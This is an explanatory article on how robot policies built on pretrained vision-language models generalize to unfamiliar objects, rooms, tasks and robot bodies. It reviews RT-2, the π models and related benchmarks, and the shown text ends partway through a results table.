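# Out-of-distribution generalization of robot policies built on large pretrained models

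## Robot policies, pretrained models and how generalization is measured

A robot policy is a rule, today almost always a neural network, that turns a robot's observations and instructions into its next movements. Engineers used to train these networks mostly on recordings from one or a few rooms. Since 2023, many groups have instead started with a large model pretrained on images and text from the web and trained it further to output movements. The web contains far more kinds of objects, rooms and phrasings than any collection of robot recordings, so the pretrained model recognizes objects the robot has never handled, but recognition by itself is not enough for the robot to grasp them.

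In-distribution performance is how well a policy does under conditions like those in its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is how well it does under conditions that differ from them in some stated way. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) lists OOD generalization among the field's open challenges. Much of the disagreement is about how far the pretrained model's breadth carries over to the robot's movements.

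### Learning from demonstrations

A policy is a probability distribution π(*a* | *o*, ℓ) over actions *a*, given an observation *o* and an instruction ℓ. The observation is usually one or more camera images plus the positions of the robot's own joints. An action is a short list of numbers, such as target joint angles, or how far to shift and turn the gripper and how wide to open it. Mehta and colleagues write the general form with the whole history of observations and actions in place of *o*, and treat policies that see only the present moment as a special case.

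Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and each recording, or demonstration, supplies a string of observations paired with the actions the person chose. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximize the average of

log π_θ(*a* | *o*, ℓ)

over all the demonstrations, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, set out for their household robot. In words, the network should give high probability to what the person did in each recorded situation. Nothing in this objective concerns situations the demonstrators never got into. (Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, improves a policy by a reward signal, often through the robot's own trial and error.)

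That gap matters because a robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes the camera view from which the policy chooses the next one. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of any path a person demonstrated, the next view differs slightly from the training data. The next action is then likely to be slightly worse, which takes the following view further from the training data. An image classifier's errors do not build up this way, because misreading one photograph does not alter the next.

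This is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of the problem. If a policy errs with probability ε per step on the situations the expert encountered, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes when it runs by itself on a task of *T* steps. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 200, the worst case is 40 mistakes per run, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent. The bound grows with the square of *T* because an early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to *T*, but the expert has to remain available to label new situations.

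Counting mistakes suits choices that are either right or wrong, but a continuous action such as a joint angle is never exactly right, and the theoretical results for such actions are more pessimistic. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that there are tasks on which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from expert recordings has a larger error in operation than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even where the effect of a small disturbance dies away quickly. Their proof sets up two possible systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be told apart from the data. A policy that imitates well enough on the data destabilizes one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually outperformed every learned policy, because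 the system settles when left alone.

The same work also found remedies that current robot policies use. These are training on demonstrations that spread widely enough around the ideal path, predicting a whole distribution of movements with a generative model, and action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of future actions at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the policy as generating each chunk in closed loop, from the current state, while the robot executes the actions within the chunk in open loop, without new observations. Chunking helps by giving the policy fewer chances to react to its own drift, but the robot cannot respond to changes until the chunk ends.

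Because a policy's errors compound, a trial can start in a scene from the training set and end in a state that no demonstration reached, which makes it hard to separate familiar tests from unfamiliar ones. Clean demonstrations make this worse because they contain few mistakes and therefore few recoveries. This is one reason Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained first on a broad, rougher mixture of robot data and then on polished demonstrations.

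### From a vision-language model to movements

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Its training data come mostly from the web and run to billions of images and words. Robot data are scarce by comparison. The demonstrations used to train RT-2, an early policy from Google DeepMind built on VLMs, took 13 robots 17 months to collect in an office kitchen. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained existing VLMs further on those demonstrations together with web data, and called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Training a pretrained model further on a narrower dataset is called fine-tuning, and the pretrained part of the resulting policy is its backbone. Motors take numerical commands rather than text, and engineers have two main ways to get these from a VLM.

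The older approach represents actions as text tokens. RT-2 describes each action by the change in the gripper's position along three axes, its rotation about three axes, the opening of its fingers, and a signal for "finished". It divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token from the model's vocabulary. An action becomes a string of eight integers, and the model learns to produce this string after the prompt "what action should the robot take?" in the same way it continues a sentence, so it needs no new parameters.

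Binning breaks down when a robot needs many commands per second. A two-armed robot with 14 controlled quantities, moving in chunks of 50 steps, would need 700 tokens per chunk. Worse, neighbouring tokens hardly differ. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, showed the effect on a toy problem, drawing a smooth curve through four given points. As they sampled the same curve more finely, from 25 up to 800 steps, a small network's error climbed steeply until it merely repeated its first value. Copying the last token is nearly always almost right, so the training signal fades. Their tokenizer compresses the chunk first:

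1. It rescales each quantity to a standard range.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, which rewrites a curve as a sum of slow and fast waves.
3. It rounds the result, so that most of the fast-wave coefficients become zero.
4. It packs the remaining numbers into a few dense tokens, slow waves first, by the same merging method that language models use for text.

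Compression shortens training considerably, but the model must still generate its tokens one at a time. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that generating a one-second chunk of actions takes about 750 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card, or roughly 1.3 decisions per second.

The newer way adds an action expert, a smaller network that takes the backbone's internal features as input and outputs continuous movements directly. In π0, the backbone has 3 billion parameters and the expert has 300 million. π0 outputs actions in chunks of 50. For each chunk, the backbone processes the images and the instruction once and only the expert runs repeatedly, which lets π0 produce about 10 chunks per second.

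π0's expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. During training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk of actions and a chunk of random noise and mixes them in some proportion τ between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all demonstration). The expert sees the mixture, the value of τ and the backbone's features, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise towards the demonstrated action. For a single number, suppose the demonstration has 0.4 and the noise happens to be −0.6. At τ = 0.3 the mixture is −0.3, and the direction to learn is +1.0. In operation there is no demonstration, so the expert starts from fresh noise, asks for the direction, moves a tenth of the way, and repeats this ten times until a clean movement remains.

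Starting from random noise helps when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If some passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that learned the average path would steer into it, while one that starts from noise can produce either demonstrated path.

Models train faster on action tokens but generate actions faster with an action expert, so π0.5 uses both. It trains for 280,000 steps on tokens, then for 80,000 more with an expert attached. The expert's parameters start at random values, while the backbone's are pretrained, and how training the expert affects the backbone is one of the main disputes about VLAs.

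### Six kinds of shift

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies unseen conditions by how they change a policy's inputs and outputs relative to a base task. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioral if an expert would now move differently. A single change can be all three. The paper derives 22 finer axes from these combinations and groups them into six broader kinds. Most of the examples below vary the paper's base task, "put carrot on plate".

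| Kind of shift | Example | Must the movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Different lighting, or a new tabletop texture | No |
| Object | A zucchini in place of the carrot | Yes, to fit the new shape |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" | No |
| Position or state | The carrot lies elsewhere, or the table is higher | Yes |
| Task or movement | "Rotate bottle" where training had "pick bottle" | Yes, in kind |
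| Embodiment | Another arm or another gripper | Yes, throughout |

An instruction shift here means new wording for the same task. An instruction with a different goal, such as "put carrot in sink", counts as a task shift. Objects can also change in ways that aren't visible. For example, a heavier carrot looks the same but needs a firmer grip. Embodiment means the particular robot body, including its arms, grippers, cameras and joints.

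The argument over pretraining starts with the last column. Web images and captions clearly contain information about lighting, vegetables and synonyms, but it is much less clear what they contain about how far to lower a wrist. Most realistic tests combine several kinds of shift, since a new kitchen brings new light, new cups and new counter heights, and you can't tell from a single success rate which of them caused the failures.

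A success rate also doesn't show how the robot failed. In an execution failure, the robot goes for the right object but the movement goes wrong, as when its fingers slip off the carrot. In a wrong-task failure, it moves competently but does something other than the instructed task. Black and colleagues therefore scored π0.5 twice in one set of trials, once for choosing the named object and once for also putting it in the right place. If a scene appears with only one task in the training data, a policy can ignore the instruction and still appear to follow it.

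### Effective robustness

The obvious way to measure robustness is to subtract: success in familiar conditions minus success in shifted ones. The trouble is that a better policy usually does better in both, and the size of the gap varies with how good the policy was to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction, effective robustness, after comparing 204 image classifiers. Carried over to robots, it reads

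effective robustness = (OOD success) − β(in-distribution success)

where β gives the OOD success one would expect from an ordinary policy with that level of in-distribution success. Researchers obtain β by testing a set of baseline models in both conditions and fitting a curve. In image classification the curve is a straight line once both accuracies go through the logit function, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds: logit β(*x*) = *w* · logit(*x*) + *b*, in the notation of *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). Ordinary classifiers lay close to that line, while CLIP, a family of models that learns from image-caption pairs, stood well above it, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) both show.

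As an invented example, suppose a shift such as a new room divides every baseline policy's odds of success by three. A baseline that succeeds 90% of the time (odds of nine to one) should then fall to 75% (three to one), one at 50% to 25%, and one at 20% to about 8%.

| Policy (illustrative) | Familiar room | New room | Raw drop | Expected from β | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 75% | 0 |
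| B | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 25% | +10 points |
| C | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 8% | 0 |

C has the smallest drop, but only because it performs poorly everywhere. A and B have the same drop, but A does only as well in the new room as its success in the familiar setting predicts, while B does better than predicted. An advocate of pretraining would want to find this kind of advantage. Even so, A succeeds more than twice as often as B in the new room, so B is not the better choice. For this reason, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings to the model it modifies, and ask that a useful intervention improve both.

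β is harder to estimate for robots than for image classifiers. A classifier can run through thousands of images in minutes, but a physical robot may get only ten attempts at a task. With ten attempts, a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, enough to hide B's advantage. The line may also not exist for robots. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, found that success in the training environment did not predict success under visual shifts for policies built on frozen vision transformers, a common type of image encoder. Anyone who uses β for robots therefore has to fit it on robot policies and check the fit. The baselines should also have had comparable training data, because a kitchen that one policy was trained in may be new to another, and the "in-distribution" column would then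 mean different things for the two policies.

### The test beds

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is one of four settings that supply much of the evidence on these questions. It contains 130 simulated tasks, each with a language instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three of its suites each vary one thing (the spatial arrangement, the object or the goal), and the fourth mixes them. It was designed to study robots that learn one task after another, and researchers have since adopted it as a general benchmark for VLAs.

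SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation after they have been trained on data from real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt two common laboratory set-ups, one with a Google mobile robot and one with a small WidowX arm, and put photographs of the real backgrounds behind the simulated objects. They found that the simulated scores of the policies they compared correlated strongly with the real ones.

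The WidowX set-up comes from BridgeData V2 (often shortened to BridgeV2), a public collection of 60,096 real-robot recordings. Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) gathered them in 24 environments on equipment that costs about $4,000. Most of the data come from seven toy kitchens, and the rest from tabletops, toy sinks and similar settings. The team recorded many different tasks in each scene so that a policy has to attend to the instruction. Other laboratories can buy the same arm, recreate a scene and then alter it, which is how Gao and colleagues built one of their two benchmarks.

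Trials in real homes come closest to the intended use. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on data that included about 400 hours of mobile-robot recordings from about 100 homes, then tested it in mock rooms and in three real homes that were absent from the data. In September 2026, the company Figure tested a humanoid in 30 rented homes. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot, but it had already trained elsewhere on all three chores (tidying, bed-making and towel-folding). The two trials' percentages are not comparable, because Black and colleagues gave credit for each completed step (half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%), while Figure counted only whole chores finished without a human stepping in.

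## The view that pretraining carries over to action

People who build VLAs argue that a robot can pick up a funnel without having handled one before. Recordings from robots teach a policy to reach, grasp and put down, and the pretrained backbone already connects the word "funnel" with the shape in the camera image. A network that has learned both should be able to apply familiar movements to objects that appear only in its web data. Since 2025 the builders have made broader claims, reporting robots that work in homes absent from their data, attempt chores that nobody demonstrated, and carry a skill over from one robot body to another.

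Most of the evidence comes from Google DeepMind's RT-2 and the π models of Physical Intelligence, a US start-up. Several RT-2 authors later worked on the π models.

### RT-2 and concepts absent from the robot data

Brohan and colleagues started from two VLMs: PaLI-X, in sizes of 5 and 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion. They trained them jointly on robot and web data, a method they called co-fine-tuning. The web data came from each VLM's original training mixture, and robot data made up about half of the total for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. The team reasoned that continuing to train a network on captions and questions about pictures would reduce how much it lost of what it had learned from them. The robot demonstrations covered only a few skills, such as picking up an object, moving it near another, standing it upright and opening a drawer.

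The main comparison was with RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million parameters and no VLM, trained on the same demonstrations. On instructions from the training data, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time, and the two large versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1 fell to 32%, while both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%. If RT-1 stands in for the baseline β, this is an effective robustness of 30 points. One policy is too little to estimate β well, but none of the other three baselines came close to RT-2 either. Two of them used image encoders pretrained for robotics and succeeded only 10% and 12% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, so pretraining on images alone was not enough.

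RT-2 also has hundreds of times as many parameters as RT-1, and its advantage might come from size. The team therefore trained PaLI-X in several ways and compared the results on the unfamiliar conditions:

| Size | Starting point | Further training | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Random weights | Robot data | 9% |
| 5 billion | Pretrained VLM | Robot data only | 42% |
| 5 billion | Pretrained VLM | Robot and web data | 44% |
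| 55 billion | Pretrained VLM | Robot data only | 52% |
| 55 billion | Pretrained VLM | Robot and web data | 63% |

At 5 billion parameters, the pretrained weights raised the score by 33 points, and continued training on web data added only two. At 55 billion, the web data added 11 points. The randomly initialized network's 9% probably overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the much smaller RT-1 reached 32% on the same tests. A 5-billion-parameter network has too many parameters to learn well from scratch on demonstrations from one office kitchen. The comparison also left out familiar tasks, so the randomly initialized network may have performed poorly everywhere, not just in new conditions.

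Another set of trials used concepts absent from the robot data. The instructions included "move apple to 3", "push coke can on top of heart", "move coke can to taylor swift" and "mueve la manzana al vaso verde". The team ran four policies one after another in identical scenes. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials and the PaLM-E version in 40%, compared with 17% for RT-1. The PaLI-X version did best on symbols (82%) and worst on arithmetic (25%), which included instructions such as "move banana near the sum of two plus one".

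These are good tests of what web data can add, because the robot had practised the movement and only the destination was new. Brohan and colleagues did not expect web data to provide new movements, and they found none. RT-2 did poorly at grasping things by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In a separate set-up, where the training data consisted of pushing blocks around a table, the robot went to the correct object and then mishandled it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana swung the wrong way because the push landed far from its centre of mass. The team attributed these execution failures to the narrow range of skills in the demonstrations.

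### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

With π0.5, Black and colleagues tried to broaden the robot data and the web data together. The 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, the type that would later do the chores, made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The remainder came from several sources:

- Arms fixed to tables or mounts in many homes. These were lighter and easier to carry, so the team could visit more homes with them.
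- Laboratory recordings from many kinds of robot, including some tasks with little bearing on tidying a house, such as grinding coffee beans.
- Text labels that name the next step in a chore, such as "pick up the pillow" for an unmade bed.
- Web data: captions, questions about images, and object locations, with extra pictures of indoor scenes and household objects.

In a second phase, the team dropped the laboratory recordings and added a small set of examples in which a person talked the robot through a chore step by step. When π0.5 runs, it first writes the next step as text and then generates movements for that step. Web knowledge can therefore help it choose a sensible step and find the object mentioned in that step.

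In the three real homes, the robots received a single command per chore, such as "place the dishes in the sink". Each chore took two to five minutes, and the team ran ten trials per task. Black and colleagues report consistent success in every home, with scores similar to those from the mock rooms. They also report that unfamiliar handles on some drawers caused problems, that the robot's own arm sometimes hid the spill it should have wiped, and that the robot occasionally opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

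To see how much the variety of homes mattered, the team retrained the model with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control model whose training data included the test rooms. This comparison is an unusually direct measure of the gap that new rooms create, and for these chores the gap had nearly closed. A model trained only on the mobile-robot data from the same 104 locations did much worse, so the other data sources also mattered.

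The team also retrained the model without one source at a time. In the test, the robot faced five objects on a kitchen counter and an instruction to move one of them into a drawer or a sink. The named object lay farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about one time in five. For unseen types, the team used a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles. The company's announcement of the model gives the results:

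| Training mixture | Seen types: right object chosen | Seen types: also put in place | Unseen types: right object chosen | Unseen types: also put in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory recordings | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in many homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

(The full model scores higher on unseen types than on seen ones because the tests differ. The seen-type figures average the drawer and the sink, while the unseen types went only into a drawer.)

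Leaving out the web data barely affected performance on seen types but lowered it by 20 points on unseen types, and 14 of those points came from choosing the wrong object. The builders would predict this, since the web data contain lighters and goggles and the robot recordings do not. Black and colleagues also conclude that web data make the biggest difference for unfamiliar objects.

The rest of the table fits less well with the idea that web data teaches recognition and robot data teaches movement. Removing the fixed-arm recordings cut the policy's accuracy in choosing unseen objects to 33%, not far above chance. The backbone may have learned about goggles from the web, but the policy needed robot data from many homes before it would reliably reach for them when told to. Removing the laboratory recordings affected movement more, and over a quarter of the correct choices did not end with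 the object in the drawer.

The version without web data was not significantly worse than the full model on whole chores in the mock rooms, although it did worse at putting varied household items into a drawer. But when the team tested the choice of steps separately, leaving out the web data made performance significantly worse. The robot did worst when GPT-4, a general model with no robot training, chose the steps from a description of the task and a list of common labels. So web data helped in choosing the next step, but only in a model that had also been trained on robot data.

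In these experiments, the version "without web data" still started from the weights of PaliGemma, a VLM already trained on web data. The 20-point loss therefore measures the value of continuing to train on web data, which in RT-2 contributed much less than starting from pretrained weights. Black and colleagues did not build a version of π0.5 without any pretraining.

### How π0.7 uses its prompt

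*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model with a different approach to training. Its backbone is Gemma 3, a VLM from Google with 4 billion parameters, and its action expert has 860 million, nearly three times as many as in π0. The team trains it with knowledge insulation, which keeps the action expert's training signal from altering the backbone. The model also receives up to six past frames from each camera, which gives it a short memory.

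The training idea concerns messy data. Besides careful demonstrations, the collection includes failed attempts, recordings of earlier policies running by themselves, corrections by human operators, first-person videos of people, and web data. A policy that imitates all of this indiscriminately ends up somewhere between the good and bad examples. Developers usually deal with this by throwing the poor recordings away. Ai and colleagues keep them and label them. During training, the prompt for each example can contain:

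1. the overall task and the current step, for instance "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler";
2. the length of the recording, as a measure of speed;
3. a quality score from 1 to 5;
4. whether the robot made a mistake in this stretch of the recording;
5. whether the commands refer to the joints or to the position of the gripper;
6. sometimes, images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.

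The team randomly leaves out parts of the prompt during training, so the policy works with whichever parts the user provides. When running it, the team always asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recorded range.

To test the labels, the team trained eight versions of the model to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the folding data, each with and without labels. With labels, performance kept rising as worse recordings were added, whereas without them more data could make the policy worse. The labels also let the team train the general model, π0.7, on data from specialist policies that had been improved by reinforcement learning on single tasks such as making espresso. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates without fine-tuning for any particular task.

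A second network generates the images of the near future. The team built it by further training BAGEL, an open image model with 14 billion parameters that had already learned from web-scale images and video. The network takes the current camera views and the text of the step, and generates a picture of the finished step from each viewpoint, including the cameras on the robot's wrists. It makes a new set whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. This makes the policy's task easier, because it only has to find the movements that lead from the present view to the pictured one. The second network is important to the team's argument because it gives web pretraining a second way to influence the robot's behaviour, separate from the VLM backbone.

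### Unfamiliar rooms, odd phrasings and reversed habits

Ai and colleagues tested instruction following in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions for tidying, using furniture or cleaning up spills, and measured the share of instructions the robot carried out correctly. π0.7 consistently did significantly better than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6.

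The training set is so large that it is hard to know how new any particular instruction is, so the team wrote some deliberately strange ones. All three models succeeded on ordinary requests such as "put the spoon to the left of the fork". π0.7 did better than the other two on requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and better still with generated images of the goal. The movement in these tests is a simple pick-up, so, like RT-2's number cards, they measure whether the policy can identify what the words refer to.

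The "reverse" tests are harder to explain by recognition alone. In the training data, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in the dish bin. The team asked the robot to do the opposite with twelve objects. It also asked the robot to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, which the training data showed only in the opposite direction. A policy that repeats what usually happened in a scene would fail both tests, and earlier models struggled. π0.7 did much better. It needed generated images to succeed on the microwave test, and Ai and colleagues credit the image model's web pretraining for its ability to turn an unusual instruction into a usable image.

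### Folding shirts on the wrong robot

With generated images in its prompt, π0.7 successfully folded T-shirts on a pair of UR5e arms 80% of the time, although nobody had recorded any folding on the UR5e. The team had collected its laundry data on light arms, which move quite differently from the heavy, industrial UR5e.

For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of controlling robots remotely. They knew the light arms well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the scoring steps, while the policy completed 85.6% of the steps. With thirty attempts, the standard error is about seven points, so the operators' and the policy's success rates are indistinguishable. The operators were making their first tries through an awkward interface and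 would presumably improve within an afternoon. Matching them is still a demanding standard, because only attempts with full marks counted as successes.

The robot also grasped the cloth differently from the operators of the light arms. They tilt the gripper and pin the fabric against the table, while the policy brought the UR5e's gripper down vertically, which suits that arm better. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy found a new strategy for the new body. However, the training data included the UR5e doing other tasks, though less often than most of the other robots. The policy may therefore have combined the way this arm normally grasps with a sequence of folds that it learned elsewhere. That would still be generalization, but of a narrower kind than controlling a robot absent from the training data.

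π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 could all set a table on a robot that had provided no data for the task, when several other kinds of robot had. When the data for packing a bag or nesting food containers came only from a pair of UR5e arms and the test used smaller arms, π0.5 did very poorly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. When the task was putting shirts into a bag with a single UR5e arm, after training on two small arms, π0.7 did better than both of the others. All three models began from a pretrained backbone, so having one did not guarantee success on the harder transfers.

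### New tasks and the air fryer

π0.7 could do some short tasks from a typed request alone, though the team had collected no robot data for them. It could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones with a cloth and spin a desk fan. Longer tasks did not work this way. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

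A person could then coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". With coaching, π0.7 loaded the air fryer, emptied it and toasted a bagel far more successfully than the earlier models, which mostly could not follow the coach. The team then used the coach's instructions to train a policy that chooses the steps, with no new recordings of movement. On five tasks, the robot running alone with this policy roughly matched its coached performance. During coaching, the person works out the order of steps and the robot has to turn each instruction into a movement, but a kitchen robot that people can teach by talking would still be useful.

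How far the air fryer result is evidence of generalization depends on what was in the model's training data. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a search of that data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some recordings in DROID, an open dataset collected with Franka robot arms. The company calls these quite different from the task in the experiment. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagreed after looking at the DROID clip, in which a Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. This has almost the same structure as putting in a sweet potato. The robot in the test had a different body and was in a different kitchen, so it could not have replayed that recording, but the sequence of open, insert and close was not new to the model.

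Across the whole set of experiments, Ai and colleagues report that tasks from the training data often succeed more than 90% of the time. Unseen tasks, and familiar tasks on a robot that has no data for them, succeed 60–80% of the time, a raw drop of very roughly 10 to 30 points. Nobody has fitted a baseline curve for these tasks, so it is unclear whether the drop is smaller than expected for a policy of that quality. Still, 60–80% is high for a model attempting something nobody showed it, and RT-2's developers observed no new movements at all.

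Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reports similar levels with a different backbone in *Qwen-VLA*. The team attached an action expert of 1.15 billion parameters to its own 4-billion-parameter VLM. It first trained the expert on text and actions without images, so that the expert would learn how sentences map to movements without relying on visual shortcuts. It then trained the two parts together on robot recordings, human video, simulation, navigation and a small share of vision-language data. On a real two-armed robot, the model averaged 76.9% under unfamiliar conditions. It scored only 26.6% on DOMINO, a test of dynamic manipulation for which it had no specific training.

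### What web pretraining can take credit for

The developers' results support the claim that a VLA can do useful things outside its training data. It is harder to tell whether web pretraining is the cause, because the recent models improved in several ways at once. π0.7 beats π0.5 almost everywhere, but both have pretrained backbones, and π0.7 also has a different backbone, a memory, a richer prompt, generated images and far more varied data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining, and the team did not train a version of π0.7 from random weights or from a weaker VLM.

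Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety in the robot data by training one model without the 20% of recordings with the most diverse tasks and another without a random 20%. Both models kept the Gemma backbone. On short unseen tasks, the model without the diverse recordings did significantly worse than the model with the random cut and the model trained on all the data, which both did well. The pretrained backbone evidently could not make up for the missing variety. This agrees with the result for π0.5, whose performance on unseen objects collapsed when it was trained without the fixed-arm recordings.

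With the same backbone and data, adding speed and quality labels to the prompt allowed the policy to benefit from poor recordings that had previously made it worse. This improved the execution of familiar tasks and does not depend on web data, although a backbone that already handles text makes such labels easy to add.

The best evidence within π0.7 for web pretraining comes from the generated images, because the team could run the same policy with and without them. The images helped with odd phrasings, shirt folding and coached kitchen tasks, and were decisive in the reversed microwave task, but made little difference on the short new tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web pretraining, because the image model had also trained on robot recordings and first-person human video. An image also gives the policy a more precise goal than a sentence can, whatever the image's origin.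 A version whose image model had learned only from robot data would settle how much the web contributed.

RT-2 is the only one of these models that its builders compared with a version trained from random weights, and its advantage was almost entirely in what the robot acted on. π0.5's gain from web data was also mainly in choosing unfamiliar objects. For gains that involve new movements or a new robot body, the builders' own experiments give stronger evidence for varied robot data than for web data as the source. Physical Intelligence attributes the air fryer skill to a combination of robot episodes and web pretraining, and its recipe relies on both. A pretrained backbone may well be what allows a policy to use such mixed data, but the evidence for that is indirect.

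## The view that understanding carries over but execution does not

If web pretraining mainly improves a robot's choice of what to act on, a policy in unfamiliar conditions should often move toward the right object but fail to manipulate it. Some researchers regard this as the typical failure of VLAs. They think the backbone lets a policy identify the goal in almost any setting, while its movements remain limited by the robot data. Success rates can't test this view because they don't distinguish attempting the wrong task from executing the right one badly.

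### Approach, grasp and success

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built a benchmark called INT-ACT to tell these cases apart. It extends the WidowX half of SimplerEnv from four simulated tasks to 50. The new tasks fall into ten groups:

- Four groups change the objects. The object to be moved is unseen, or the target it should go on, or both, or the two are familiar but form an unfamiliar pair, such as a carrot and a sponge.
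- Three groups change the instruction, with a less common verb, a negation, or a description ("a purple object") in place of a name.
- Three groups add distracting objects, instructions that need common sense, or both.

"Unseen" here means absent from BridgeV2, because the team could not inspect π0's private training data. The team ran each task from 24 starting arrangements with three random seeds each, for 72 attempts per task. For every attempt, they recorded whether the gripper ever came within 5 cm of the object to be moved (which they call intention), whether it grasped the object, and whether the task succeeded.

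π0 took part in two versions. Fang and colleagues trained one on BridgeV2 alone, starting from PaliGemma. The other was Physical Intelligence's released model, which had already trained on many kinds of robot, with further training on BridgeV2. Magma and SpatialVLA are VLAs from other groups, and Octo is a much smaller policy without a VLM backbone. The averages over the suite, in percent, were:

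| Policy | Approached the object | Grasped it | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| π0, broad robot pretraining, then BridgeV2 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Octo Small | 31.5 | 13.9 | 1.6 |

Every VLA tested reached the right object far more often than it finished the task. Fang and colleagues conclude that VLMs give robot policies a general notion of what to do, but that the policies are weak at turning this into control.

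Octo's results support the first half of that conclusion. Octo Base approached the right object in 75% of attempts in the original scenes but only 42% across the suite, while the BridgeV2-only π0 fell from 100% to 90%. Some of the difference may come from size, since Octo Base has 93 million parameters and π0 more than 3 billion. A VLM backbone also doesn't guarantee a robust approach. SpatialVLA, an exception among the VLAs, always approached the right object in the original scenes, but when the carrot's destination changed from a plate to a keyboard, it came near the carrot in only 21% of attempts.

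Surprisingly, the version of π0 trained on more robot data did worse at all three stages, but the two versions also differ in how many numbers they use for the robot's state and actions. The released model uses 32 for each, to suit many robots, and pads the unused ones with zeros. Fang and colleagues used exactly seven for each in the BridgeV2-only version and found that this improves performance.

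### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliar conditions

The BridgeV2-only π0 gives the clearest test, because its robot data are public. Its results in the original scenes and seven of the ten groups were:

| Condition | Approached | Grasped | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 100 | 87.2 | 68.1 |
| Unseen object to move | 91.3 | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| Unseen target | 99.2 | 71.1 | 44.2 |
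| Both unseen | 91.3 | 75.7 | 55.9 |
| Familiar objects, new pair | 99.0 | 81.6 | 60.8 |
| Less common verb | 99.3 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
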